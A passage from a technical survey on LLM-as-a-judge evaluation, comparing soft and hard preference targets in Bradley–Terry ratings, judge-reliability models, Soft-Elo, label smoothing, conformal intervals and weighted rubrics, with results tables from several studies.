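A model's win rate is the average of q over the prompts. Suppose two models each beat the baseline on 60 of 100 prompts. If the judge is 90% sure of every verdict on the first model and 60% sure of every verdict on the second, their win rates are 58% and 52%, whereas hard labels would give both 60%.

This rule rewards wins the judge is confident about, which need not be large, as in the spelling mistake example.

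### Do soft targets produce better rankings?

*Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge* compared soft and hard targets. GPT-4-Turbo judged every pair of 20 models on AlpacaEval's prompts, and the study fitted Bradley–Terry ratings to its preference probabilities in three ways. The hard version counted any probability above 0.5 as a win, the rounded version counted probabilities from 0.475 to 0.525 as ties, and the soft version used the probabilities themselves. The study compared the resulting rankings with Chatbot Arena's, which is based on human votes.

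| Fit | Spearman correlation | Kendall correlation | Pairs in the wrong order, out of 190 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard | 0.844 | 0.663 | 32 |
| Rounded | 0.848 | 0.674 | 31 |
| Soft | 0.854 | 0.684 | 30 |

Soft targets came first, but they corrected only two more pairs than hard labels did (last column, derived from the Kendall correlations), which could easily be due to chance. Adjusting for the judge's preference for long answers made a much larger difference, raising the Spearman correlation of the soft round robin from 0.854 to 0.964.

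The study mainly aimed to measure cycles and other contradictions in a judge's preferences. For each prompt, it checked whether the judge's three comparisons among three models were consistent. GPT-4-Turbo was inconsistent on 4.0% of prompts when the models were far apart and on 8.5% when all three were close. GPT-3.5-Turbo was inconsistent on 21% to 23% of prompts, however close the models were.

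Most of these contradictions involved ties. Without the band of probabilities that counted as ties, the rates fell to 0.2–2.9% for GPT-4-Turbo and 0.2–2.0% for GPT-3.5-Turbo, so true cycles were rare.

Cycles were rarer still after averaging over prompts. There were none among the 20 models when the judge saw both orders and repeated each comparison. When the judge was called only once per comparison, with the order chosen at random, one cycle appeared: Qwen1.5-72B beat Yi-34B, Yi-34B beat Claude 3 Opus, and Claude 3 Opus beat Qwen1.5-72B.

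A milder inconsistency remained in the averaged results. With GPT-4-Turbo as the judge, GPT-4-Turbo and GPT-4o were level, and GPT-4o beat Claude 3 Opus 68% of the time. Bradley–Terry would then predict the same 68% for GPT-4-Turbo against Claude 3 Opus, but GPT-4-Turbo won 72%, a difference of about 33 Elo points. Differences of this size can reorder close models when the baseline changes. Only 20% of the models kept the same rank across all 20 possible baselines.

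Recording preference strength does not remove these contradictions. Fang and colleagues note that all the models in their general family, including the ordered ones, assume transitivity, as Bradley–Terry does. More detailed verdicts therefore do not help these models reproduce a cycle.

### When hard labels do better

Soft targets can make a ranking worse when the judge's probabilities contradict one another. Qian and colleagues tested this on SummEval, a dataset of 100 news articles with 16 machine-written summaries each. They had eight small open models compare every pair of summaries in both orders on coherence, consistency, fluency and relevance. They then checked the resulting ranking for each article against human scores.

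Hard labels gave a higher average correlation for six of the eight judges. For Qwen2.5-7B, for example, the correlation was 0.446 with hard labels and 0.424 with soft ones. Gemma 2 9B, the best judge, did slightly better with soft labels, at 0.504 against 0.500.

If a judge's probabilities fitted the Bradley–Terry model exactly, hard and soft targets would give the same ranking. Overconfidence that multiplied every log-odds by the same number would not change the ranking either, because it would only stretch the distances between ratings. But when a judge's probabilities conflict, no set of ratings matches them all, and a few extreme probabilities can have too much influence. Hard labels limit that influence by keeping only the direction of each preference.

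Combining the eight judges reversed the result, with soft targets reaching 0.494 and hard labels 0.473, probably because averaging cancels many of the judges' individual errors. Soft targets may also be safer on a leaderboard, which averages over many comparisons, but the experiment did not test this because it ranked answers to the same prompt rather than models over many prompts.

### Estimating each judge's reliability

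When several judges supply probabilities, a plain soft fit is equivalent to averaging them first, so a nearly random judge counts as much as a good one. Qian and colleagues address this with BT-σ, which gives each judge k its own parameter t(k) (they write it as σ with a subscript, hence the name):

P(judge k prefers A to B) = σ((a − b) / t(k))

A small t(k) means the judge responds strongly to differences in quality. If A leads by one logit, a judge should prefer A with probability 0.88 if t(k) = 0.5 and 0.62 if t(k) = 2. The program estimates the ratings and the judges' parameters together, without human labels. During the fit, it divides each judge's errors by t(k), so judges with less consistent preferences have less influence.

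This partly solves the problem of choosing a slope, because the program estimates how steep each judge's preferences are compared with the others'. The overall scale remains arbitrary, since doubling every rating and every t(k) leaves the predictions unchanged. With one judge, the parameter has no effect on the ranking.

The table gives average Spearman correlations with human scores on SummEval and on Topical-Chat, which contains 60 conversations with six possible replies each.

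| Method, using all eight judges | SummEval | Topical-Chat |
|---|---|---|
| Average probability of winning | 0.452 | 0.546 |
| Hard Bradley–Terry | 0.473 | 0.573 |
| Soft Bradley–Terry | 0.494 | 0.585 |
| BT-σ with hard labels | 0.483 | 0.602 |
| BT-σ with soft targets | 0.505 | 0.598 |

Estimating reliability improved both kinds of fit on both datasets. But the gain over an ordinary soft fit was only about 0.01, and the significance tests compared the new methods with average probabilities, not with the soft fit. On SummEval, all eight judges together barely beat Gemma 2 9B alone, which scored 0.504. The method is still useful when nobody knows which judge is best. On SummEval, the inverse of t(k) correlated at 0.72 with the judges' accuracy, so BT-σ's estimates roughly showed which judges to trust.

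BT-σ learns which judges are consistent, but a consistent judge can still be systematically wrong. If most judges prefer long answers, the method can't distinguish that shared bias from quality. It also needs access to token probabilities.

*A Judge-Aware Ranking Framework for Evaluating Large Language Models without Ground Truth* (Xu, Tan and colleagues, 2026) uses almost the same formula with ordinary verdicts. It multiplies the rating gap by a parameter γ(k), which plays the role of 1/t(k), and counts ties as half-wins. γ(k) estimates a judge's reliability but not the strength of its individual preferences. In the paper's simulations, ignoring differences between judges gave biased ratings, and more data only narrowed the confidence intervals around the wrong values.

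Ten LLM judges also ranked 20 older models on Chatbot Arena conversations. The Spearman correlation with the human ranking was 0.996 with the judges' reliability included and 0.970 without it. Including reliability moved GPT-4 from third place to first, in line with the human votes. But its rating was only 0.003 above Claude-v1's, with an interval of about ±0.21 around each, so the new ranking did not establish that GPT-4 was better than Claude-v1.

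Xu and colleagues also report that their intervals were 5.4% narrower on average. But the gap between the highest and lowest ratings was 32% smaller, so the intervals were wider relative to the distances between models. Narrower intervals are evidence of greater precision only if the rating scale stays the same.

One reliability parameter per judge cannot describe judges who value different things. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Heterogeneous Judge-Aware Ranking with Sensitivity, Disagreement, and Confidence*, give an example in which a coding expert prefers a correct but terse answer, while two general judges prefer a polished one with a fatal bug. Pooling their votes favours the faulty answer, and extra votes only make the result look more certain. Their model adds a term for systematic disagreement:

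log-odds that judge k prefers A to B = γ(k) (a − b) + u(k) × (v(A) − v(B))

In the simplest case, u(k) is how much weight judge k gives to some other quality, such as technical correctness, and v is how much of that quality each answer has. The program infers both from patterns in the verdicts. On Chatbot Arena data, this model predicted 65% of unseen verdicts correctly, while the ordinary fit and the version with only reliability parameters both predicted 58%. On MT-Bench, the figures were 76% and 70%.

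A model that predicts each judge better may not produce a better overall ranking. Its consensus still follows the panel, so in the coding example it ranks the faulty answer first. But unlike a single rating, the model also shows that the expert disagreed.

### Evidence from reward models

Developers face a similar choice when they train reward models, which score answers during the training of other models. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) trained a reward model to predict a distribution over ordered grades, then added labels that marked answers as good, normal or bad. Across four model sizes, the labels raised average accuracy by 0.3 to 1.0 percentage points on the three benchmarks without known contamination. The gain is small, and the labels describe the quality of each answer, not the difference between two. *Geometric-Averaged Preference Optimization for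 Soft Preference Labels* (2024) trained language models directly on soft targets, where q is the probability that one answer is preferred. Using these targets in the standard loss worked poorly when most preferences were only moderately confident. Multiplying the model's predicted reward gap by 2q − 1, which gives an evenly balanced pair no weight, worked better. The same change would be a mistake on a leaderboard, because an evenly balanced pair is evidence that two models are close.

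## Does keeping preference strength change the ranking, or only the distances?

A judge can put models in the right order and still get the distances between them wrong. Suppose human votes give three models ratings of 1400, 1500 and 1600, and a judge's verdicts give them 1300, 1500 and 1700. The judge has perfect rank fidelity, with a Spearman correlation of 1. Its scale fidelity is poor, with a mean absolute error of (100 + 0 + 100)/3, or about 67 Elo points. The judge's ratings imply that the top model beats the bottom one 91% of the time, while the human ratings imply 76%.

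When Kargi and Salinas tested soft targets against human votes, the distances between models became much more accurate, but the ranking hardly improved. The ranking is enough for someone who only wants the best model, but someone deciding whether a better model is worth a higher price also needs the distances.

### The Soft-Elo test

Their method, Soft-Elo, uses the score gaps that eight judges produced for 55 models in the Chatbot Arena pipeline described earlier. It turns each gap s into a soft target, σ(βs), for the Bradley–Terry fit. The slope β is the value that best predicts human votes from the judge's gaps, excluding ties.

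To imitate the arrival of a new model, Kargi and Salinas held out each of the 55 models in turn:

1. They fitted β to human votes between the other models, so no vote on the held-out model affected it.
2. They rated the other 54 models from the judge's soft targets.
3. They kept those ratings fixed and found the rating that best fitted the held-out model's own soft targets.
4. They compared this rating with one calculated in the same way from human votes.

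They also rated every model from hard labels. The table gives the mean error in Elo points and the Spearman correlation with the human ranking.

| Judge | β | Error, hard labels | Error, soft targets | Correlation, hard labels | Change with soft targets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.36 | 63.4 | 17.1 | 0.943 | +0.003 |
| Gemma4-26B-A4B | 0.54 | 55.9 | 15.7 | 0.976 | −0.011 |
| Gemma4-E4B | 0.38 | 48.2 | 21.0 | 0.926 | +0.012 |
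| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.58 | 47.4 | 14.4 | 0.968 | −0.002 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 0.60 | 46.0 | 13.6 | 0.967 | +0.003 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.41 | 43.9 | 24.5 | 0.868 | +0.004 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.46 | 34.5 | 19.8 | 0.956 | +0.009 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.50 | 27.5 | 16.7 | 0.968 | +0.005 |

The average error fell from 45.9 points to 17.9, while no correlation changed by more than 0.012. How well a judge ordered the models was only loosely related to how well it preserved the distances between them. With hard labels, Gemma4-26B-A4B had the best order but the second-largest error, and Llama-3.3-70B had the worst order but a smaller error than most judges.

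The score gaps did contain information about individual comparisons. When the judge and the human voter both picked a winner, they picked the same one 53% of the time where the gap was smallest and 85% of the time where it was above four points.

The improvement in scale held up in several further tests. Kargi and Salinas recalculated the human ratings 200 times from resampled votes, and soft targets had the smaller error every time, by about 27 points on average. The average correlation was 0.926 with soft targets and 0.920 with hard labels, a difference they do not claim is significant. On a newer set of Arena comparisons, soft targets cut the error by 45% to 79% and changed the correlation by at most 0.015. Fitting β also required human votes on only a few models. In a test with three judges, the error was 19.2 points when β was fitted to votes on five models and 17.8 points when it was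 fitted to votes on 44 models.

Soft targets also made the ratings less sensitive to the wording of the prompt. Three judges graded up to 5,000 comparisons in five formats, including scales of 0–1, 0–5 and 0–100. Depending on the judge, the error varied between formats by 14 to 28 points with hard labels and by 1 to 3 points with soft targets. If a format changes the size of the gaps, refitting β for that format absorbs most of the change.

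A follow-up test in *JudgeArena* (Lushtaku, Kargi and colleagues, 2026), a software package for running judge benchmarks, used a fixed slope of 0.3 instead of fitting one. Soft targets again gave a smaller error than hard labels, but their error was still 54 points. The test used only 2,000 comparisons among 20 models, which probably explains part of the error. In the Soft-Elo study, the median error with soft targets fell from 86 points with five comparisons per model to 19 points with 200. The two studies share authors, so the follow-up is not independent confirmation.

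### How hard labels stretch the scale

With hard labels, the judges rated the weakest quarter of models 61 points too low on average and the strongest quarter 40 points too high. The scale was too wide at both ends, as in the three-model example.

Kargi and Salinas attribute the stretching to the loss of the score gaps. But hard labels can stretch the scale even when every win is equally large, because a label of 1 records A's win as certain, although a human voter might well have preferred B. When a human voter and a judge both picked a winner, they agreed only 72% to 78% of the time, depending on the judge.

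Suppose people agree with a judge 75% of the time, whichever model it picks. If the judge prefers A on a share w of prompts, people prefer A on a share

0.75w + 0.25(1 − w) = 0.5 + 0.5(w − 0.5)

The human win rate is therefore only half as far from 50% as the judge's:

| Judge's win rate for A | Elo gap from the judge | Human win rate for A | Elo gap from people |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 70 | 55% | 35 |
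| 80% | 241 | 65% | 108 |
| 95% | 511 | 72.5% | 168 |

One reason for such a difference is that a judge applies the same preferences every time, while each human vote comes from a different person. Han and Kim (*Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking*, 2026) measured this consistency on 4,000 Chatbot Arena comparisons among nine models. For 23 pairs of models with a clear human favourite, they checked how many verdicts a random sample needed to identify that favourite at least 95% of the time. Twenty-five verdicts were enough for 22 of the pairs when Claude Haiku 4.5 or Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite was the judge, but for only 15 with human votes. When a judge shares the voters' general preferences but is more consistent, the models it prefers win by larger majorities and the ratings move further apart.

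*JuStRank* (Gera, Boni and colleagues, 2024) compared 48 judges on the answers of 63 systems and also found that decisive judges exaggerated the gap between strong and weak systems. When Kargi and Salinas combined their eight judges by taking the most common verdict on each pair, the error rose to 56.0 points, from an average of 47.6 for single judges. Voting removes some of the judges' individual errors, so the combined verdicts are more consistent, which should stretch the scale further. Ties may also contribute, since each tie pulls two ratings together, and human voters called a tie in about 40% of comparisons while the judges did so in 13% to 47%.

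Soft targets slightly overcorrected the stretching, leaving the weakest quarter of models 12 points too high on average and the strongest quarter 24 points too low.

### The same improvement without score gaps

If overconfident labels cause the stretching, moving every label towards 0.5 should reduce it, even without using the score gaps. Kargi and Salinas tested this with label smoothing, which replaces each 1 with a constant c and each 0 with 1 − c, and leaves ties at 0.5. With c = 0.75, an answer that wins 9 to 8 and one that wins 8 to 2 both get a target of 0.75.

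| Target for a win | Mean error over eight judges |
|---|---|
| 1 (hard label) | 45.8 |
| 0.95 | 35.4 |
| 0.85 | 19.5 |
| 0.75 | 17.5 |
| 0.65 | 27.0 |
| 0.55 | 40.9 |
| Soft-Elo, depends on the gap | 17.8 |

The constant 0.75 did as well as Soft-Elo on average, and better for five of the eight judges. (Some figures differ slightly from the main results because this test used one β per judge, fitted to votes on all the models.)

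The comparison favours the constant, because Kargi and Salinas picked 0.75 after seeing which value gave the smallest error, while they fitted β to human votes without using the rating errors. The difference of 0.3 points is therefore not evidence that smoothing is better than Soft-Elo.

Most of the improvement does not depend on hindsight, however. A developer who had guessed 0.85 would still have removed 26 of the 28 points that Soft-Elo removed. A developer could also choose the constant in advance by measuring how often the judges agree with human voters and using that rate as c. The eight judges agreed with human voters on 74% of comparisons where both picked a winner, which is almost exactly the best constant. Anyone with enough human votes to fit β can measure this rate, but the rule would need its own test on held-out models.

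The results also depend on how β is fitted. When Kargi and Salinas included human ties as targets of 0.5, β fell by almost half and the average error rose by about 7 points, far more than the difference between Soft-Elo and the best constant.

Most of the gain in scale fidelity can therefore come from making overconfident labels less extreme, without measuring preference strength. Score gaps are one way to decide how far to shrink the labels. Kargi and Salinas point out that score gaps, unlike a constant, also let a developer test a judge before using it, by checking whether its larger gaps go with higher human agreement.

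Mean absolute error also favors any method that shrinks ratings, so a lower error is not enough to show that ratings contain more information about the models. With c = 0.55, a model that won every comparison would have an average target of 0.55, equivalent to a lead of only 35 points over a typical opponent. These ratings hardly distinguish the models, yet their error was 40.9 points, compared with 45.8 for hard labels.

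Smoothing cannot explain an improvement in the ranking, because in a balanced round robin it moves every win rate towards 50% by the same proportion and leaves the order unchanged. Score gaps can change the ranking, as they do in the ten-prompt example, but only if some models win narrowly and lose heavily. In the Arena data, stronger models tended to win more often and by larger gaps, so counting wins and averaging gaps would usually give a similar order.

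The study also has limited ability to detect a better order, because its human reference consists of wins, losses and ties. Suppose soft targets lowered a model's rank because its few losses were serious failures. If people had voted for that model on most prompts, the human ranking would still place it high, and the change would count as an error. The small changes in correlation show that soft targets reproduce the order of human votes about as well as hard labels do, but not whether they would better reproduce a ranking by average quality.

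### Where the order changed

Soft targets did improve the order when there were few comparisons. Kargi and Salinas ranked the models separately on prompts in 13 languages and compared each ranking with the human ranking for all languages together. With soft targets, the correlation rose in 12 languages and fell slightly in Japanese. The table gives averages over the eight judges for some of these languages.

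| Language | Prompts | Correlation, hard labels | Correlation, soft targets |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 13,423 | 0.920 | 0.923 |
| Chinese | 2,308 | 0.854 | 0.888 |
| Japanese | 903 | 0.807 | 0.801 |
| French | 331 | 0.666 | 0.736 |
| Portuguese | 285 | 0.645 | 0.745 |
| Czech | 217 | 0.661 | 0.691 |
| Persian | 158 | 0.680 | 0.778 |

We would expect this if score gaps partly make up for missing comparisons. When a model has only a few results, one lucky narrow win can change its rank, and a soft target limits that win's effect. With thousands of prompts, lucky and unlucky results mostly cancel out. The gains for single languages are uncertain because the samples are small, but their direction is fairly consistent.

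The order also improved when Kargi and Salinas combined all eight judges, although score gaps explain little of the gain:

| Method | Mean error | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Average single judge, hard labels | 47.6 | 0.936 |
| Average single judge, soft targets | 18.5 | 0.942 |
| Eight judges, most common verdict | 56.0 | 0.958 |
| Eight judges, average soft target | 15.9 | 0.963 |

With hard labels, using eight judges instead of one raised the correlation by 0.022. Switching the eight judges to soft targets added only 0.005, well within the uncertainty of either figure. The soft targets accounted for the improvement in scale, but most of the improvement in order came from the extra judges, which require eight evaluations per comparison.

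Soft targets made the model ranking much worse for two judges on ComparIA, a collection of French-language votes. Qwen3-32B's correlation with the human ranking fell from 0.808 to 0.577, and Qwen3.5-27B's fell from 0.845 to 0.660. The correlations for the other five judges in this test rose by 0.015 to 0.029. For the two Qwen judges, the size of the score gap barely predicted whether people would agree with the judge, so the fitted slopes were only 0.13 and 0.14. At those slopes, even a four-point gap becomes a target of about 0.63.

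A low slope shrinks the distances but should not by itself change the ranking. The ranking more likely changed because the sizes of the gaps were mostly noise, which hard labels discard. When Qwen3-32B graded the same answers in the opposite order, it changed its winner in 46.8% of comparisons. The hard-label method records those cases as ties, while a soft target based on the average gap can still favour one answer.

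Despite the worse rankings, the error in Elo points fell from 62.4 to 49.7 for Qwen3-32B and from 82.9 to 47.8 for Qwen3.5-27B. A developer who looked only at the error would have mistaken the change for an improvement. Kargi and Salinas recommend checking how often a judge reverses its preference when the answers swap places, and whether larger gaps go with higher agreement. Only the second check requires human votes. If a judge fails either check, they advise choosing a different one.

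The high correlations in the main study also depend partly on having 55 models of very different strengths. The nine models that Han and Kim ranked, which include Gemini 2.5 Pro, o3 and Claude Opus 4, were harder to order. With hard labels, the rankings from their five judges had Kendall correlations with the human ranking from 0.17 to 0.89, which means each judge put between two and 15 of the 36 pairs in the wrong order. GPT-6 Luna did worst, but it ran with reasoning turned off, which may have affected the result.

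Some of these errors reflected systematic preferences. Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5 both ranked Claude Opus 4 fourth, while people ranked it seventh. Soft targets are unlikely to correct such errors, because a judge that prefers a model's style will probably also give it higher grades. Kargi and Salinas note that their method keeps any bias in a judge's scores towards models from its own family.

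### Intervals for a new model's rating

A judge's systematic errors also make ordinary confidence intervals too narrow. Resampling the comparisons shows how much a rating might vary by chance, but each resample contains the same biases. Kargi and Salinas therefore used conformal prediction, which sets an interval's width from errors on models whose human ratings are known.

In each test, they calibrated on 27 such models. They divided each model's error by its standard error from resampling and sorted the 27 ratios from smallest to largest. For a 90% interval, they took the 26th ratio, q. A new model's interval is its judge-based rating plus or minus q times its standard error. For example, if q is 4 and the standard error is 10 points, the interval extends 40 points either way.

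The median interval width was 132 to 261 points with hard labels, depending on the judge, and 74 to 143 with soft targets. Both kinds of interval contained the human rating roughly as often as intended, or slightly more often. Even at the smallest median width, an interval extended about 37 points either way, so the intervals would rarely be narrow enough to determine the order of neighbouring models near the top of a leaderboard.

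The method guarantees its coverage only if the new model's error comes from the same distribution as the calibration errors. Kargi and Salinas tested cases where this condition fails by calibrating on one dataset and applying the result to two others. The intervals were supposed to contain 90% of human ratings, but they contained 71.2% on the newer Arena data and 82.4% on the French data. Recalculating q from models in each new dataset raised coverage to about 94% on both, but this requires human ratings for those models.

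The slope transferred much better than the intervals. Reusing the original β raised the average error by less than one point on either dataset. This test excluded the two Qwen judges, whose score gaps had failed on the French data.

The intervals also have to work for models released after the ones used for calibration. In a test with three cutoff dates in May 2025, intervals based on earlier models contained 93.0% of later models' human ratings with soft targets and 77.8% with hard labels. The cutoffs were only weeks apart, so the test is limited evidence about models released much later.

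### When the grades exaggerate the gap

Graded scores preserve the size of a gap, but that size can still be wrong. *A Memorization Floor for LLM Refinement of Decompiled Code* (Asjad, 2026) studied programs that language models had rewritten to make them easier to read. The originals came from a decompiler, a tool that reconstructs source code from a finished program and usually gives variables meaningless names. Claude Haiku 4.5 graded the original and rewritten versions from 1 to 5, and a human volunteer who did not know the study's hypotheses graded 20 of the same pairs.

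| Criterion | Human gap | Judge's gap | Judge's gap relative to the human's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naming | 2.55 | 3.55 | 1.4 times |
| Structure | 0.60 | 1.35 | 2.3 times |
| Comments | 3.45 | 3.85 | 1.1 times |
| Overall usefulness | 1.25 | 3.45 | 2.8 times |

On overall usefulness, the judge's grades had a Spearman correlation of 0.77 with the volunteer's, and both preferred the rewritten code in at least 18 of the 20 pairs. But the judge's average gap between the two versions was 2.8 times as large as the volunteer's. Most of the difference came from the original code, which the volunteer gave 3.00 on average and the judge 1.30. The volunteer's average for the rewritten code was 4.25, and the judge's was 4.75.

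This is weak evidence about how far judges exaggerate in general. The only human rater was a volunteer with no experience of reverse engineering. When the volunteer graded four pairs a second time, only a quarter of the grades were the same. Asjad had not planned this comparison in advance and notes that neither set of grades has been validated, so the volunteer may have been too generous to the original code.

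Hard labels cannot have caused this exaggeration, because the gaps come directly from the grades. If a judge doubled every gap, fitting the slope to human votes would halve the slope and correct the error. But here the exaggeration ranged from 1.1 times for comments to 2.8 times for overall usefulness, so no single slope could correct both.

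## What do separate criteria recover that one verdict hides?

In Asjad's study of decompiled code, the judge exaggerated the gap between two versions of a program far more on some criteria than on others. A single grade for each program would have hidden this difference. To get separate results, a researcher gives the judge a rubric, a list of explicit criteria to assess one by one. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (Chen, Han and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes analytic rubrics, which grade several qualities on a scale, from atomic rubrics, which ask only yes-or-no questions. Each yes-or-no answer is as coarse as a win-or-lose verdict, but several add up to a graded score.

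### From yes or no to a score

Let v(k) be 1 if an answer passes criterion k and 0 if it fails, and let w(k) be the weight of that criterion. The weights add up to 1, and the answer's score is

score = Σ w(k) v(k)

With five equally weighted pass-or-fail criteria, an answer can score 0, 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 or 1, so the gap between two answers can take 11 values, from -1 to 1. Kargi and Salinas' pipeline also averages its six criteria equally, but it grades each one from 1 to 10.

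The total restores some information about the size of a win but discards which criteria each answer passed. Ten criteria allow 1,024 different patterns of passes and fails but only 11 equally weighted totals. In this invented example, answer A is accurate but long and technical, while answer B is short and readable but wrong:

| Criterion | A | B | Equal weights | Accuracy first | Style first |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
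| The facts are correct | Pass | Fail | 0.25 | 0.40 | 0.10 |
| It covers the whole question | Pass | Fail | 0.25 | 0.40 | 0.10 |
| It is under 100 words | Fail | Pass | 0.25 | 0.10 | 0.40 |
| It uses plain language | Fail | Pass | 0.25 | 0.10 | 0.40 |
| **Score of A** | | | **0.50** | **0.80** | **0.20** |
| **Score of B** | | | **0.50** | **0.20** | **0.80** |

With equal weights the answers tie, although they pass entirely different criteria. Either answer can win if the weights change, even though the judge's eight judgments stay the same. A wins whenever the two accuracy criteria have more than half of the total weight. Someone must therefore still decide how much each quality counts, but with a rubric readers can see that decision and apply their own weights to the same judgments.

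### Learning the weights from people

*LLM-Rubric* (Hashemi, Eisner and colleagues, 2024) introduced an early method that learned from human ratings how to combine the criteria. GPT-3.5 answered nine questions about conversations between users and technical-support chatbots. Eight concerned qualities such as naturalness, conciseness and citation quality, and the ninth was how satisfied the user would be, from 1 to 4. The program asked each question separately and kept the probability of every possible answer.

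A small neural network then used all these probabilities to predict how each of 24 human raters would answer. Some of its parameters applied to all raters and others to just one, so the network could learn that one rater cared more about citations than another, or gave higher grades.

The predictions of overall satisfaction had a root-mean-square error below 0.5 points, about half the error of GPT-3.5's unadjusted answers. Hashemi and colleagues also tried using only the answer to the satisfaction question, adjusted for each rater. This helped, but the predictions were still poor, so the other eight questions must have supplied information missing from the overall answer. However, the network needs training ratings from each person whose judgments it predicts.

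### Weighting by importance

Without such ratings, many evaluations give every criterion the same weight. *Not All Criteria Matter* (Yang, Pan and colleagues, 2026) shows how minor criteria can then outweigh an essential one. In response to a question about the capital of France, one answer says only "Paris", while another names the wrong city but includes a heading and a friendly closing. If the correct city, the heading and the closing are each one criterion, the wrong answer scores 2/3 and the right one 1/3.

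The method asks an LLM to compare the criteria two at a time, in both orders, and say which matters more for the prompt. If the LLM picks the same criterion both times, that criterion should get α times the weight of the other. Otherwise, the two should get equal weights. A program puts these ratios in a matrix and uses the matrix's principal eigenvector as the weights, which match the ratios exactly if the ratios are consistent with one another.

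In the example, α = 3 gives correctness a weight of 0.6 and the other two criteria 0.2 each, so the right answer wins by 0.6 to 0.4. With α = 2, the answers tie. For one essential criterion to outweigh m equally minor ones, α has to be greater than m, so for any fixed α, a long enough list of minor criteria can still outweigh the essential one.

On six sets of answer pairs with preference labels, the method was 1.3 to 4.2 percentage points more accurate than equal weights, with an average gain of 2.6 points. Asking the LLM to give all the weights at once gained only 0.2 points. The 2.6-point gain may be slightly optimistic because Yang and colleagues chose α separately for each benchmark, although accuracy changed little once α was at least 2. For ten criteria, the comparisons take 90 LLM calls per prompt, but the resulting weights apply to every answer to that prompt.

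### Weighting by certainty

Another approach gives less weight to criteria on which the judge is unsure. In *Rubric Judgments Lack Uncertainty*, Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026) have the judge assess each criterion under six paraphrases of the same instruction. The majority verdict decides whether the answer passes the criterion, and the more the six verdicts disagree, the less the criterion counts.

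To turn a split vote into a weight, the program uses about 2,000 earlier judgments whose correct answers are known, and measures how far the average vote in each was from the correct answer. It then measures how far the new vote is from unanimity. The new judgment's weight is roughly the share of earlier judgments that were off by at least that distance. A unanimous vote therefore gets the full weight of 1 before rescaling. If five of six votes agree, the distance is 1/6, and if a quarter of the earlier judgments were at least that far off, the weight is about 0.25.

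Across three judges and five benchmarks, accuracy was on average 4.7 points higher than with equal weights and a single wording, with gains ranging from 1.5 to 13.4 points. Using the majority votes with equal weights gained only 1.2 points, so most of the improvement came from the weights.

However, a judge is often surer about a word limit than about tone, even when tone matters more. In one of the paper's examples, an anxious person asks for help with an interview. People prefer a warm answer to a curt one, but the judge wrongly credits the curt answer with empathy, so it wins by 4/5 to 3/5. Suppose the judge is sure about the other four criteria, which each have a weight of 1, and the empathy criterion has a weight of w. The curt answer then scores (3 + w)/(4 + w) and the warm one 3/(4 + w). Lowering w narrows the curt answer's lead, but it stays ahead for any w above zero. A majority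 vote would correct the mistake if it changed the empathy judgment itself.

The choice of criteria can matter far more than their weights. On RubricBench, a benchmark with human-checked criteria, Qwen 3.8 Max was 79.1% accurate with equal weights. When the criteria came from an LLM instead, its accuracy fell to 53.8%, barely better than chance, and weighting by certainty raised it only to 55.1%. On ResearchQA, another benchmark in the study, the same switch lowered accuracy by only 2.6 points.

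### Weights once the criteria are fixed

In *From Structure to Validity*, Qian, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested more elaborate ways to combine the same judgments, keeping the criteria and the judge's results fixed. One version arranged the criteria in a hierarchy, with related criteria under a common heading. Another, from *Rethinking Rubric Generation for Improving LLM Judge and Reward Modeling* (2026), gave less weight to criteria whose results tended to be correlated. The table shows how often the higher-scoring answer was the preferred one.

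| Calculation | DeepSeek-V4-Flash as judge | Llama 3.1 405B as judge |
|---|---|---|
| Flat list | 73.2% | 73.0% |
| Hierarchy | 72.6% | 71.3% |
| Flat list, adjusted for overlap | 72.2% | 73.3% |
| Hierarchy, adjusted for overlap | 72.5% | 71.3% |

No version beat the flat list with both judges. The flat list already weighted each criterion by its importance, which an LLM had rated from 1 to 5, so the experiment shows that refining those weights added little. It did not test equal weights, so it does not contradict the gains from importance weights. In Yang and colleagues' experiments, the same adjustment for overlap beat equal weights by an average of 1.7 points.

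The hierarchy helped more while the judge was assessing the criteria. Qian and colleagues edited correct answers so that they violated known criteria, then asked the judges to find those violations. Showing the judges the headings above each criterion improved the results in all six tests, by 0.5 to 4.3 points.

### When the rubric does not determine a winner

The weights on the criteria can change the winner only when the criteria conflict. If A is at least as good as B on every criterion and better on at least one, A wins under any positive weights. In HUMAINE, a dataset in which people compared models on four criteria, 78% of comparisons had such a winner. *When Rubrics Do Not Decide* (Pan, Xia and colleagues, 2026) studies the comparisons in which criteria conflict.

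Let w(k) be the weight of criterion k, and let x(k) be 1 if A is better on it, −1 if B is better and 0 if they are equal. A's lead is Σ w(k) x(k), and the rubric determines that A wins only if this sum is positive for every set of weights the rubric allows. Suppose each of four criteria must have between 20% and 40% of the weight. If A is better on three and B on one, A's three criteria have at least 60%, so A leads by at least 0.2. If A is better on two, B is better on one and they tie on the fourth, A's two criteria could have 40% in total and B's one could also have 40%. The lead could then be zero, so the rubric does not determine a winner.

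On HUMAINE, these limits settled another 2.5% of comparisons. The added verdicts contradicted people's overall choices more often, in 3.9% of cases compared with 0.9% for the comparisons without conflicts.

LLM judges often pick a winner even when the criteria conflict. In one experiment, the prompt stated which of two answers was better on each of five criteria, so the judges did not have to assess any text. It instructed them to declare no winner if the criteria conflicted, and it forbade them to count criteria or invent weights. Six open models with reasoning turned off got every clear case right, but they named a winner in 9% to 81% of the 1,345 conflicts. The experiment then swapped the labels A and B. All 577 choices that stayed with the same answer followed the majority rule that the prompt had forbidden, going to the answer that was better on more criteria.

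With reasoning turned on, three models broke the rule only twice in 9,720 judgments of this kind. But better reasoning cannot supply weights that the rubric leaves out. GPT-6.1-sol judged 200 pairs of answers with conflicting results, each in both orders. It never named a winner when the prompt contained a rule for conflicts. Without that rule, it named one in 176 of the 400 cases, and in 119 of those (29.8% of all cases) it did not state its assumption. A reader could not tell which part of such a verdict came from the rubric and which from the judge. To measure this, *When Judgment Becomes Noise* by Feuer, Tseng and colleagues (2025) proposes calculating how much of a judge's overall verdict its own criterion results explain.

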